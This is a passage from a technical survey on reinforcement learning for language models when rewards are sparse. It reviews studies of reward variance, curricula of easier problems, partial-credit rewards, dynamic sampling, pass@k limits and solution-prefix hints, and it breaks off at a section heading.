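PPO had the least effect on prompts with little initial reward variation. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the later change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO but only 0.05 for SFT. PPO left the average training reward nearly unchanged (0.110 before and 0.102 after), while SFT raised it to 0.493. The same PPO setup did improve the model on a translation dataset with more variation, raising its reward from 0.175 to 0.239, slightly more than SFT did.

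These comparisons don't establish the cause, because prompts with little variation may also be the ones where sampling rarely finds a good answer. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with only six to ten possible outputs. They could calculate the reward of every output and, from those rewards, the exact expected gradient, which rules out exploration as an explanation.

Each network first learned several labels per example and spread its probability evenly over them. In the next stage, one label per example was correct and earned a reward of 1, while every other label earned −1. For 10% of the examples, the correct label was not among those the network had learned for that example, so nearly all its outputs earned −1.

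Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on that 10% in 5,000 passes over the data. It had no difficulty with the other examples, and SFT quickly learned both kinds. The result was the same for three networks, two trained on images and one on pairs of sentences. It also held when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so the obstacle was the lack of variation rather than the low reward.

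Razin and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that training time grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning but only as $\ln(1/\text{STD})$ for SFT. With rewards of 1 and −1, $\text{STD}^2=4p(1-p)$, so the bound for reinforcement learning grows as $1/p$ when $p$ is small. This agrees with the earlier estimate of how many steps it takes to double a small success rate.

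### Larger steps, more randomness and a little imitation

On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues compared SFT with three common ways to get PPO to start learning. The rewards below are averages over three runs.

| Change | Values tried | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Higher temperature | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
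| Entropy bonus | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| SFT before PPO | Full SFT phase | 0.537 |

None of the changes to PPO's settings raised the training reward. A higher learning rate, like Adam's rescaling, doesn't change each prompt's share of the gradient, and extra randomness mostly adds more bad answers. However, Razin and colleagues changed one setting at a time and did not vary batch size, $\lambda$ or advantage normalization. The calculations for all-fail batches suggest that these three settings should matter most.

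After a short SFT phase that used 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual training steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. Before PPO, the briefly tuned model scored noticeably lower than the fully tuned one, so PPO closed most of that gap. This suggests that a few examples can be enough for reinforcement learning to start improving the model.

The 1% figure may not apply to current models. SFT probably taught the model here, in part, to answer the question instead of continuing the passage, and instruction-tuned models already answer questions. A model that attempts the task but lacks the skill to solve it may need more examples.

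### A path search that the model never completes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, excluded SFT to see what else could get a model learning when it starts with zero rewards. The model must find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph, where several branches spread out from a central node, to the end of one branch. The prompt lists the links between nodes and names the start and end of the path. For example, if node 4 is the center and the links run from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 7, the path from 4 to 7 is 4, 2, 7. The model earns 1 for the right path and 0 for anything else.

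Nothing at the center of the graph shows which branch is correct. The model has to follow a branch in its written reasoning, go back if it reaches the wrong end, and try another. On a graph with ten branches of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path. Picking a branch at random and following it without error would succeed one time in ten, so the model apparently could not follow a long branch reliably either.

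Prakash and Buvanesh drew five attempts per prompt and tested four methods. All four finished with a success rate of zero, for partly different reasons:

- **Plain reinforcement learning.** They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Every group was all-fail, so every advantage was zero.
- **VinePPO.** They sampled three continuations from each step, and later more, but none succeeded, so no step earned credit.
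- **Progress rewards.** These reward a step for raising a second model's chance of success. When the second model was also unable to solve the task, the rewards were zero.
- **Best-of-N training.** This rewards a model for getting at least one of $N$ attempts right. When nearly all attempts fail, the method gives failures very large negative weights, and the model began to repeat characters.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried progress rewards with two stronger second models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. The signal was denser, with nonzero advantages at 50% to 60% of steps, but the model being trained still solved nothing and often filled its answers with repeated text. The researchers suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from the one in training for the resulting rewards to help.

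Best-of-N training failed even on graphs with five branches of length five, which plain reinforcement learning could solve. Its failure is therefore due to its own instability as well as the lack of successes.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO learned in fewer updates than Dr. GRPO there, though each of its updates took longer. Because all four methods worked on these graphs, a basic programming error is unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs, although Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions of several methods. None of the four used a learned critic, so the experiment does not test how PPO's critic behaves during a long run of zero rewards.

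### Which easier instances helped

Plain reinforcement learning succeeded once Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easier graphs into the training data in equal proportion, though not every kind of easier graph worked.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Solved the hard graphs? | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Yes | A search that also worked on larger graphs |
| Two branches of length five | No | To try two branches and then answer |
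| Five branches of length two | No | To look up the target in the list of links |
| All three kinds | Yes | To solve every kind of graph in the mixture |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. It could solve the easy graphs with shortcuts that don't work on the hard ones.

The progress-reward test gives further evidence of transfer. The model that solved about 65% of the larger graphs had trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, so the procedure it learned also worked beyond the sizes it trained on. Adding the hard graphs to the training mixture raised the success rate to about 85%.

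Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including all available difficulty levels because it is hard to know in advance which easy instances will help the model learn the right procedure. They tested this advice on one model and one kind of puzzle, with the levels mixed in equal proportions. One drawback is that the model initially fails every attempt at a quarter of the prompts in the four-part mixture. Another is that, on other tasks, easy problems can interfere with learning on hard ones.

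*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified, one-layer language model. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains and names a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain containing that point. If a fixed share of the training problems start near the end, the model learns through policy gradient to follow the links in time that grows with the square of the chain length $n$. If all the training problems start far from the end, the model's outputs stay almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

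A model that guesses between the two ends is right half the time, so the reward in this proof is not sparse. But in the identity $\nabla p=p\mu$, $\mu$ is close to zero even though $p$ is about 0.5, because lucky guesses involve much the same reasoning as unlucky ones. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss this problem.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations whose variables are all 0 or 1, with eight attempts per prompt. After training on only the hardest systems, the model solved 52.9% of them, which is about chance. Training on a mixture of difficulties raised this to 96.2%. The model still reached 91.6% when the longest dependency chains in the training mixture were about two-thirds as long as those in the test.

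A second experiment used a 100-million-parameter model already trained on worked solutions to simpler arithmetic problems. After training on hard problems alone, it solved 43% of the hard test problems in at least one of 128 attempts, compared with 85% after training on a mixture of hard and easier problems. Coin-flip guessing would almost always produce a right answer within 128 attempts, so it cannot explain the 43% score. This makes the second experiment a better test of sparse rewards than the first. Difficulty mattered here too, as it did on the star graphs. Training only on very simple examples did not prepare a model for the hardest ones.

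### Partial scores first, then pass or fail

Programming offers another way to get a first signal, because a program can pass some of its tests without passing all of them. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this with problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They replaced the game's diagrams with a new text-based programming language, so that the starting model could not have seen solutions written in it.

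In the HAS family of problems, the model must write a program that accepts tapes containing a given pattern of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, and tested it on 100 others. They compared three reward schedules.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
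| 1 only if the program passes every test | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rose for about 100 steps, then leveled off with almost no complete solutions |
| Share of tests passed, then the binary reward | Stayed below 1% complete solutions for about 450 more steps, then rose to nearly 100% |

Neither partial scores nor the binary reward worked alone. Partial scores can favor programs that never become correct. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes all the tests where accepting is correct, without checking for the pattern. The binary reward does not favor such programs, but it works only if the model sometimes produces a complete solution to reinforce.

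The first phase appears to have made complete solutions rare instead of practically absent. Each training step sampled 768 programs. If 0.1% of them were correct, the model would find a solution about every 1.3 steps. At 0.01%, it would find one about every 13 steps, which is slow but still provides some correct programs for the binary reward to reinforce.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", meaning abrupt improvement after a long apparent plateau, and interpret it as the moment when the model finds the key strategy. But ordinary policy-gradient learning could produce much the same curve. If each step raises $p$ in proportion to $p^2$, as in the earlier calculation for plain policy gradient, about 90% of the time needed to go from 0.1% to 50% passes before $p$ reaches 1%. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the model found the strategy suddenly or slowly reinforced it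 throughout the plateau.

The same long plateau and sharp rise appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and with the Qwen model on programs that simulate bouncing balls. The first phase also made learning faster and steadier on REGEX, a Manufactoria family where the starting model had a small chance of success. It did not work on PREPEND, a harder family, where the partial score rose a little and then stopped, and the model never wrote a complete solution.

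As an alternative to partial scores, Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families and then on one of two intermediate ones before moving to HAS. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult, but only training on REGEX, which also involves matching patterns, led to nearly complete success on HAS. The other family, COMPR, treats the colors as digits and compares numbers. As with the star graphs, the easier problems had to use a procedure similar to that of the hard ones.

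Partial scores seem to help mainly at the start of training. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared them with binary rewards on ordinary programming problems. Partial scores made early learning faster, but by the end they improved single-attempt accuracy only slightly. The binary reward did better when models had many attempts per problem.

### A task where easy problems were not enough

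*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) describes a case where mixing in easier instances is not enough. The model must write a program that transforms a colored grid, given three input-output examples. The programming language has 119 operations. A depth-1 program applies one operation, such as a rotation, while a depth-2 program combines two, such as a rotation and a change of color.

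After SFT on depth-1 programs alone, Qwen3-8B failed all 500 depth-2 test problems with 512 attempts at each, or 256,000 attempts in total. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate would be below about 0.0012% with 95% confidence.

Ma and Anand then trained models with GRPO on problems of mixed depth, with 64 attempts per prompt. None of their four runs learned to combine operations, but other things went wrong in three of them. One used a learning rate that was too low, another lost its depth-1 skill, and in a third the reward fell under a strong KL penalty. Only one run, with a 4-billion-parameter model, clearly improved on depth-1 problems, from 38.7% to 50.5%. The four runs are therefore weaker evidence that mixing depths cannot work here than four failures without these faults would be.

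SFT on depth-2 programs did work. With 100 examples, the model solved about 18% of depth-2 problems within 64 attempts, and with 250 it solved about 34%. The examples had to require two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for instance, does not, because a single 180-degree rotation gives the same result. When the training programs had shortcuts like this, success stayed at or below 1%.

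Reinforcement learning then added little. Starting from the model trained on 100 depth-2 examples, GRPO raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points but made no detectable difference with 512 attempts. PPO produced no detectable gain. It used $\lambda=0.95$, which can severely impair PPO on long answers, but these programs are only about 20 tokens long, so the first token still receives more than a third of the final reward. Two kinds of partial credit, one for correct parts of a program and one for matching some of the outputs, did not help GRPO either.

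At the start of this training, fewer than 2% of the model's attempts at depth-2 problems succeeded. GRPO increased the log-probability of incorrect programs about three times as fast as that of correct ones. Ma and Anand attribute this to the rarity of successes, which left GRPO unable to single out the correct programs.

The result conflicts less with the star-graph study than it first appears to. Depth-1 problems resemble the graphs with branches of length two, because a model can solve either without learning what the harder problems require. There is also no level between one operation and two that could help a model progress from one to the other. The models here wrote their programs directly, while the star-graph model could search in its written reasoning. Starting from examples with artificial reasoning steps did not change the outcome, but Ma and Anand did not test free-form reasoning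 with backtracking.

### From synthetic tasks to real ones

In a synthetic task, the model, the algorithm and the hard problems can be held fixed while the training data changes, so any improvement can be attributed to the data. Such experiments don't measure how often real problems have a suitable easier version. Any large star graph has smaller versions that the same procedure solves, and a program can generate as many as the developer wants, but a difficult proof may depend on an idea that appears in none of the easier problems available.

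These puzzles also require little outside knowledge, which makes the results easier to interpret but excludes missing knowledge, a common reason for failure. If a model has never learned a theorem that a proof needs, practice on easier problems may not supply it. Easier problems are most likely to help when the model can already perform the individual steps and needs to learn to combine them over longer solutions.

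On both real and synthetic tasks, a starting score of zero is only an estimate of the model's success rate. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts on the HAS test problems, but if the attempts were independent, that result is still consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.023%. A remedy that seems to produce the first success may therefore be making very rare successes more common.

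Evidence from practical tasks suggests the same but is less controlled. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning projects, describes a run that earned no reward in 156 steps. The same setup began to improve when the developers switched to an easier starting task. They now stop a run if its first steps produce no rewards and no groups with mixed results.

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) uses a similar approach for a model that controls robots. The starting model succeeded in about 2% of episodes on three sets of simulated tasks and 0.4% on a set of longer ones. On most tasks in another collection, it almost never succeeded. Training began with the first three sets, and the developers added harder tasks once the model could sometimes complete them using skills it had learned on the easier ones.

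*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It trained robot policies with PPO, either from the start or after they had imitated synthetic demonstrations of the target tasks. The starting policy and PPO settings were otherwise the same. Imitation raised the final success rate by 28.7 percentage points when the tasks changed and by 55.9 points when the positions of objects changed.

Across 57 tasks, runs that began PPO with no observed successes ended with an average success rate of 26.0%, while those that began with at least one ended at 91.7%. This gap can't be attributed to early successes alone, because the tasks differed in difficulty and every run that started at zero was in the group without demonstrations. The 26.0% average shows that PPO can sometimes learn even when the measured starting success rate is zero.

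## Trials of choosing problems and spending more attempts

On real benchmarks, developers can keep the reward and the algorithm fixed and change only which problems the model attempts and how often. This can work only if the model sometimes succeeds, and the compute it needs grows quickly as successes become rarer.

### The price of one success

To have a 95% chance of at least one success at a prompt, a developer needs

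$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

independent attempts. That is about 300 at $p=0.01$ and about 30,000 at $p=0.0001$. If each attempt takes 4,000 tokens, the model writes 1.2 million tokens in the easier case and 120 million in the harder one, for a single prompt.

| Success rate p | Average attempts until the first success | Attempts for a 95% chance of one | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
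|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 300 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 0.16% |

Many systems sample with a top-p cutoff, which removes the least likely tokens at each position. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cutoff can reduce the probability of an unusual solution to exactly zero, in which case no number of attempts will produce it.

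### Discarding groups with identical scores

Dynamic sampling is the best-known way to avoid updates on uninformative groups. ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced it in *DAPO* (2025), which modifies GRPO in several ways. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 attempts at each.
2. Score the attempts and discard every prompt whose attempts are all right or all wrong.
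3. Keep the remaining groups and draw more prompts until there are 512 groups.
4. Update the model on those 512 groups.

GRPO already gives the discarded groups an advantage of zero, so discarding them loses nothing. Each update now averages over 512 informative prompts, which makes it less noisy.

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems and added its changes one at a time. The scores are average accuracies on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem.

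| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain, eight points. Each step needed more attempts, but the model reached the same accuracy in fewer steps, so total training time did not rise much. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and adding the techniques in a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to contribute.

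The gain may also have little to do with sparse rewards. *DAPO* introduces dynamic sampling to handle prompts that the model always solves, which became more common during training. It does not report how much of the gain came from dropping these prompts and how much from dropping prompts that the model always failed.

Dynamic sampling avoids updates on uninformative groups but still has to generate them. Suppose half the prompts have $p=0.5$ and half have $p=0.001$. To collect 512 mixed groups of 16, the system must sample about 1,008 prompts. Half of its attempts go to the hard prompts, but those prompts supply only about eight of the 512 groups it keeps.

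*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) mainly objects that when every prompt gets the same number of attempts, the method almost always discards hard prompts, and training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. The model gets no training signal from a discarded problem, but it can still improve on that problem if skills transfer from others, and the prompt may then pass the filter later.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reports an ablation in which dynamic sampling with eight attempts per prompt raised the training objective but not accuracy, and used substantially more computation. The paper suggests that the filter sometimes removed the correct responses to a prompt and kept the worse ones. *DAPO*'s published rule keeps or drops all of a prompt's responses together, so the ablation may have tested a different version of the rule.

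### RAFT and Reinforce-Rej

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) separately tested the effects of dropping prompts whose attempts were all wrong and prompts whose attempts were all right. They used Reinforce, the plain policy gradient without a critic, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each iteration used 1,024 mathematics prompts with four attempts at each.

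In the ablation on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, removing all-wrong prompts raised the training reward significantly. Removing only all-right prompts had little effect. Removing both, which Xiong and colleagues call Reinforce-Rej, gave a slightly better reward and kept the model's answers more varied.

They also tested RAFT, which fine-tunes the model only on its own correct answers, and RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate of every method. The scores are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks.

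| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Rejecting uniform groups raised Reinforce's score by 2.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama, to about the level of GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its answers then became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

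Much of this result depends on the reward of −1 for failure. Without a baseline, a group of answers that are all wrong lowers the probability of everything the model wrote, with full weight, without indicating what would be better. With a reward of 0 for failure, the same group would contribute nothing to the update. GRPO also ignores such groups, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this implicit filter explains most of its advantage over Reinforce.

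One result from the same experiments does not fit that explanation well. Subtracting each group's mean reward also gives an all-wrong group zero weight, yet it did not raise the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. The difference may come from how the two methods weight mixed groups. When one of four attempts succeeds, Reinforce-Rej weights the success +1 and each failure −1, while subtracting the mean gives +1.5 and −0.5.

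The ablation did not include PPO, where rejecting all-fail groups could remove a source of noise, since errors in the critic's predictions give those groups nonzero advantages. But the critic would still have to train on the rejected groups. At $p=0.01$ with 16 attempts per prompt, 6.7% of the attempts in the remaining groups would be successes, so a critic trained only on those groups would learn to predict a success rate nearly seven times too high.

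### Choosing prompts before sampling

To avoid generating wasted attempts, a developer has to predict which prompts will give mixed results. One way is to use each prompt's history. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that recently gave a strong learning signal and mixes them with new ones in later batches. It stores only the prompts, so the model writes new answers each time. This greatly reduced the number of uninformative groups and raised accuracy faster at first, but the baseline eventually caught up. This suggests that better selection saves time but doesn't improve the final result.

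A prompt that the model has not yet tried has no history to use. *Where Groups Split* (2026) proposes a probe, a small predictor, to estimate in advance whether attempts at a prompt will differ in score.

Screening each prompt with a few attempts is simpler but unreliable. Even at $p=0.1$, eight attempts all fail 43% of the time. A developer who permanently dropped every prompt with eight failures would lose many that the model could have learned from. Screening with eight attempts also takes as much sampling as a GRPO group of eight, so it is worthwhile only if the developer uses the result more than once. The estimates also go out of date because $p$ changes during training.

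Another option is to make a prompt informative again by changing how the model samples. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for each prompt according to its history, and reports better average and majority-vote accuracy in mathematics. This seems better suited to prompts that the model always solves, since a little randomness is much more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

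### Curricula that follow the model

A curriculum starts with problems that the model sometimes solves and adds harder ones as $p$ rises. A group of 16 attempts at a problem has mixed results 15% of the time at $p=0.01$ and 56% of the time at $p=0.05$. If practice on easier problems raises $p$ that far on a hard problem, most of its groups become useful for training. This depends on skills carrying over from the easier problems, which happened with only some of them in the star-graph experiments.

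In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a problem's difficulty by how many attempts a model needed to solve it, averaged over three runs of up to 256 attempts. Problems that took more than 32 attempts formed the "Frontier" group, and problems the model never solved formed the "Beyond" group.

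In each of three rounds, the researchers took new measurements, fine-tuned the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to ten Frontier and ten Beyond problems, and then ran GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to include enough solvable problems. If Beyond problems dominated, they widened the range toward easier ones, because training on Beyond problems alone would have produced mostly all-fail groups.

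On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 (500 competition problems), the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, 226 of the 538 previously unsolved problems were solved, but 38 previously solved problems no longer were, leaving 350 unsolved.

The comparison with plain GRPO both changes the order of the problems and adds teacher solutions, so the gain can't be attributed to the curriculum alone. Each round has only twenty teaching examples, but Razin and colleagues also found that a small amount of imitation could get reinforcement learning started. Measuring a thousand problems, at up to 768 attempts each, could also require as many attempts as 94 of *DAPO*'s training steps, before any resampling.

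### Giving hard prompts more attempts

A developer can sample hard prompts more often instead of discarding them. An adaptive system draws attempts in rounds and stops sampling a prompt once it has enough successes and failures to compare. Prompts of medium difficulty finish early, which leaves more attempts for the hard ones. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes this kind of adaptive sampling and notes that it can be combined with *DAPO*'s filter. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) similarly argues against drawing the same number of answers for every prompt in RAFT-style training.

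Giving hard prompts more attempts helps only if those attempts are moved from easier prompts or added to the total budget. With 8,192 attempts at prompts with $p=0.01$, a developer can expect about 82 successes whether they make 16 attempts at each of 512 prompts or 300 at each of 27. The first allocation yields about 76 informative groups, and the second about 26.

How many attempts a hard prompt should get depends on what the developer wants to optimize. Suppose the gradient from prompt $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the prompt gets $n_i$ attempts. If the only noise comes from the number of successes, and $\mu$ has a similar length for every prompt, the total noise is proportional to

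$$\sum_i\frac{w_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}$$

For a fixed total number of attempts, this is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $w_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. The ordinary policy gradient weights all prompts equally, so a prompt with $p=0.01$ should get only a fifth as many attempts as one with $p=0.5$. Maximum likelihood uses $w_i=1/p_i$, so the hard prompt should get ten times as many attempts as the other. Spending more attempts on hard prompts therefore makes most sense when the objective also gives them more weight. Similarly, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but strengthens the update from rare correct answers on the hard prompts that pass the filter.

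The direct evidence for larger groups is modest. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) increased the number of attempts per prompt from 8 to 32. If each attempt has a success probability of $p=0.01$, this would raise the share of informative groups from 7.7% to about 27%. When allowed many tries, the model trained with 32 attempts solved slightly more problems than the one trained with 8, but the model it started from still solved more.

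NVIDIA's ProRL project (for "prolonged reinforcement learning") trained for thousands of steps, until progress stalled or reversed. *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes a follow-up that increases the number of attempts per prompt.

None of these methods helps when $p$ is effectively zero. Xia and colleagues make this point about filtering, curricula and adaptive allocation, so they add hints to the problem instead.

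### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

If these remedies only work on problems that the model already solves occasionally, reinforcement learning may only make rare successes common. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k measures reliability when $k$ is small and approximates the share of problems that the model can solve at all when $k$ is large.

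Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 then rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models were better at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them at larger $k$, often in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a run on olympiad problems, training raised pass@1 on the training set from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

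The choice of algorithm made little difference. PPO, GRPO, DAPO and three others all ended with a pass@1 more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. A small KL penalty, which might have preserved the starting model's variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the temperature after training recovered only part of the loss. Imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

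Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the starting models' results. Their argument that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the starting model is weaker, because it depends partly on the probabilities that the starting model assigns to the trained model's answers, which they measured on only two problems.

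Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes that the losses occur because training does not sample rare successes in time. The vulnerable problems have success rates between about 0.2% and 10%. Small groups of attempts at these problems often contain no success, while updates from easier problems change the shared parameters and can make the rare solutions even rarer.

To test this, Zhou sampled eight answers to each problem from a frozen copy of the starting model. If all eight failed, Zhou replaced the usual GRPO update on that problem with a KL penalty that kept the trained model close to the frozen copy. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this gave better results than ordinary GRPO, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or many. The result also suggests that a model may lose the ability to solve problems that filtering discards, particularly if every batch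 consists of other problems. That would be a more serious objection to filtering than the model's failure to learn those problems.

ProRL's developers argue that training long enough expands the range of problems a model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from. It separated three sources of improvement: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. After subtracting cases where the reverse happened, the third source added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

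Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just five still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2 improved on physics entirely by finishing its answers more often. That result depends partly on Yang's exclusion of problems where the starting model ran out of tokens. Counting those as unsolved would give ProRL v2 a net gain of 6.7 points from newly solved problems. All the starting models had already learned long reasoning, so they may have had less left to discover.

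Two smaller results from 2026 weakly support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it was already right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so these successes were not rare. *What Broke & Why* reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 values match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline may be a single problem.

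The clearest counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. After supervised fine-tuning on the task, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts, and after subsequent reinforcement learning it solved 96.3%. It solved 33 of the problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before. It also solved more problems with eight attempts after reinforcement learning than with 256 before.

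Plain reinforcement learning also had very uneven effects in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. The average change was only −0.5 points, but training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered that of a Llama model on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which long training expanded the range of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak. That could explain why the gains are small in mathematics, which many starting models have been trained on extensively, and larger for an unfamiliar kind of output.

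Part of the disagreement comes from how many attempts are used to test whether a model can solve a problem. A problem that a model fails in all 256 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If training raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, the problem will usually look newly solvable if the original model had 256 attempts, but already solvable if it had 10,000.

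## Trials of hints, partial solutions and replayed successes

When a model almost never solves a problem, a developer can raise its success rate by supplying the opening of a known solution, a hint, or an answer from an earlier run. Rewards then become common enough to learn from. But the model must eventually solve the problem without help, and what it learns with help doesn't always carry over.

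### Starting from the opening of a solution

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens for each. Their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), puts the opening of a known solution, called a prefix, into the prompt:

1. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Let the starting model attempt the problem from each cut, and keep the shortest prefix that leads to a success. If none does, pick a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
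3. Tell the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it ends.
4. Train with GRPO on an equal mixture of problems with and without their prefixes.

The model never trains on the prefix itself, only on what it writes afterwards.

Suppose the model begins the 24 puzzle with "8 ÷ 8 = 1" in one attempt out of 50, and finishes correctly from there one time in 20. Its success rate is one in 1,000, so about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the prompt already includes that first step, 34% of groups contain one.

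Qu and colleagues report that training without prefixes eventually reached a reward on only about 6% of the hard problems. Their final comparison gives higher percentages because it allows 16 attempts per problem and longer answers. It covers 256 hard problems and two competitions, AIME and the Harvard–MIT tournament HMMT.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
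|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with and without prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard, with and without prefixes + 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, with and without prefixes + 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

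On the hard set, prefixes raised pass@16 by nearly ten points but pass@1 by only two, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve occasionally. The model trained on these same problems, so the competition scores, which also improved, are a better test of general skill.

The starting model's score of 0.6% also shows that it could already solve some of the hard problems occasionally, so on at least some of them POPE made rare successes more common. The experiment can't show how well POPE works when the success rate is one in a million.

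### When easy problems get in the way

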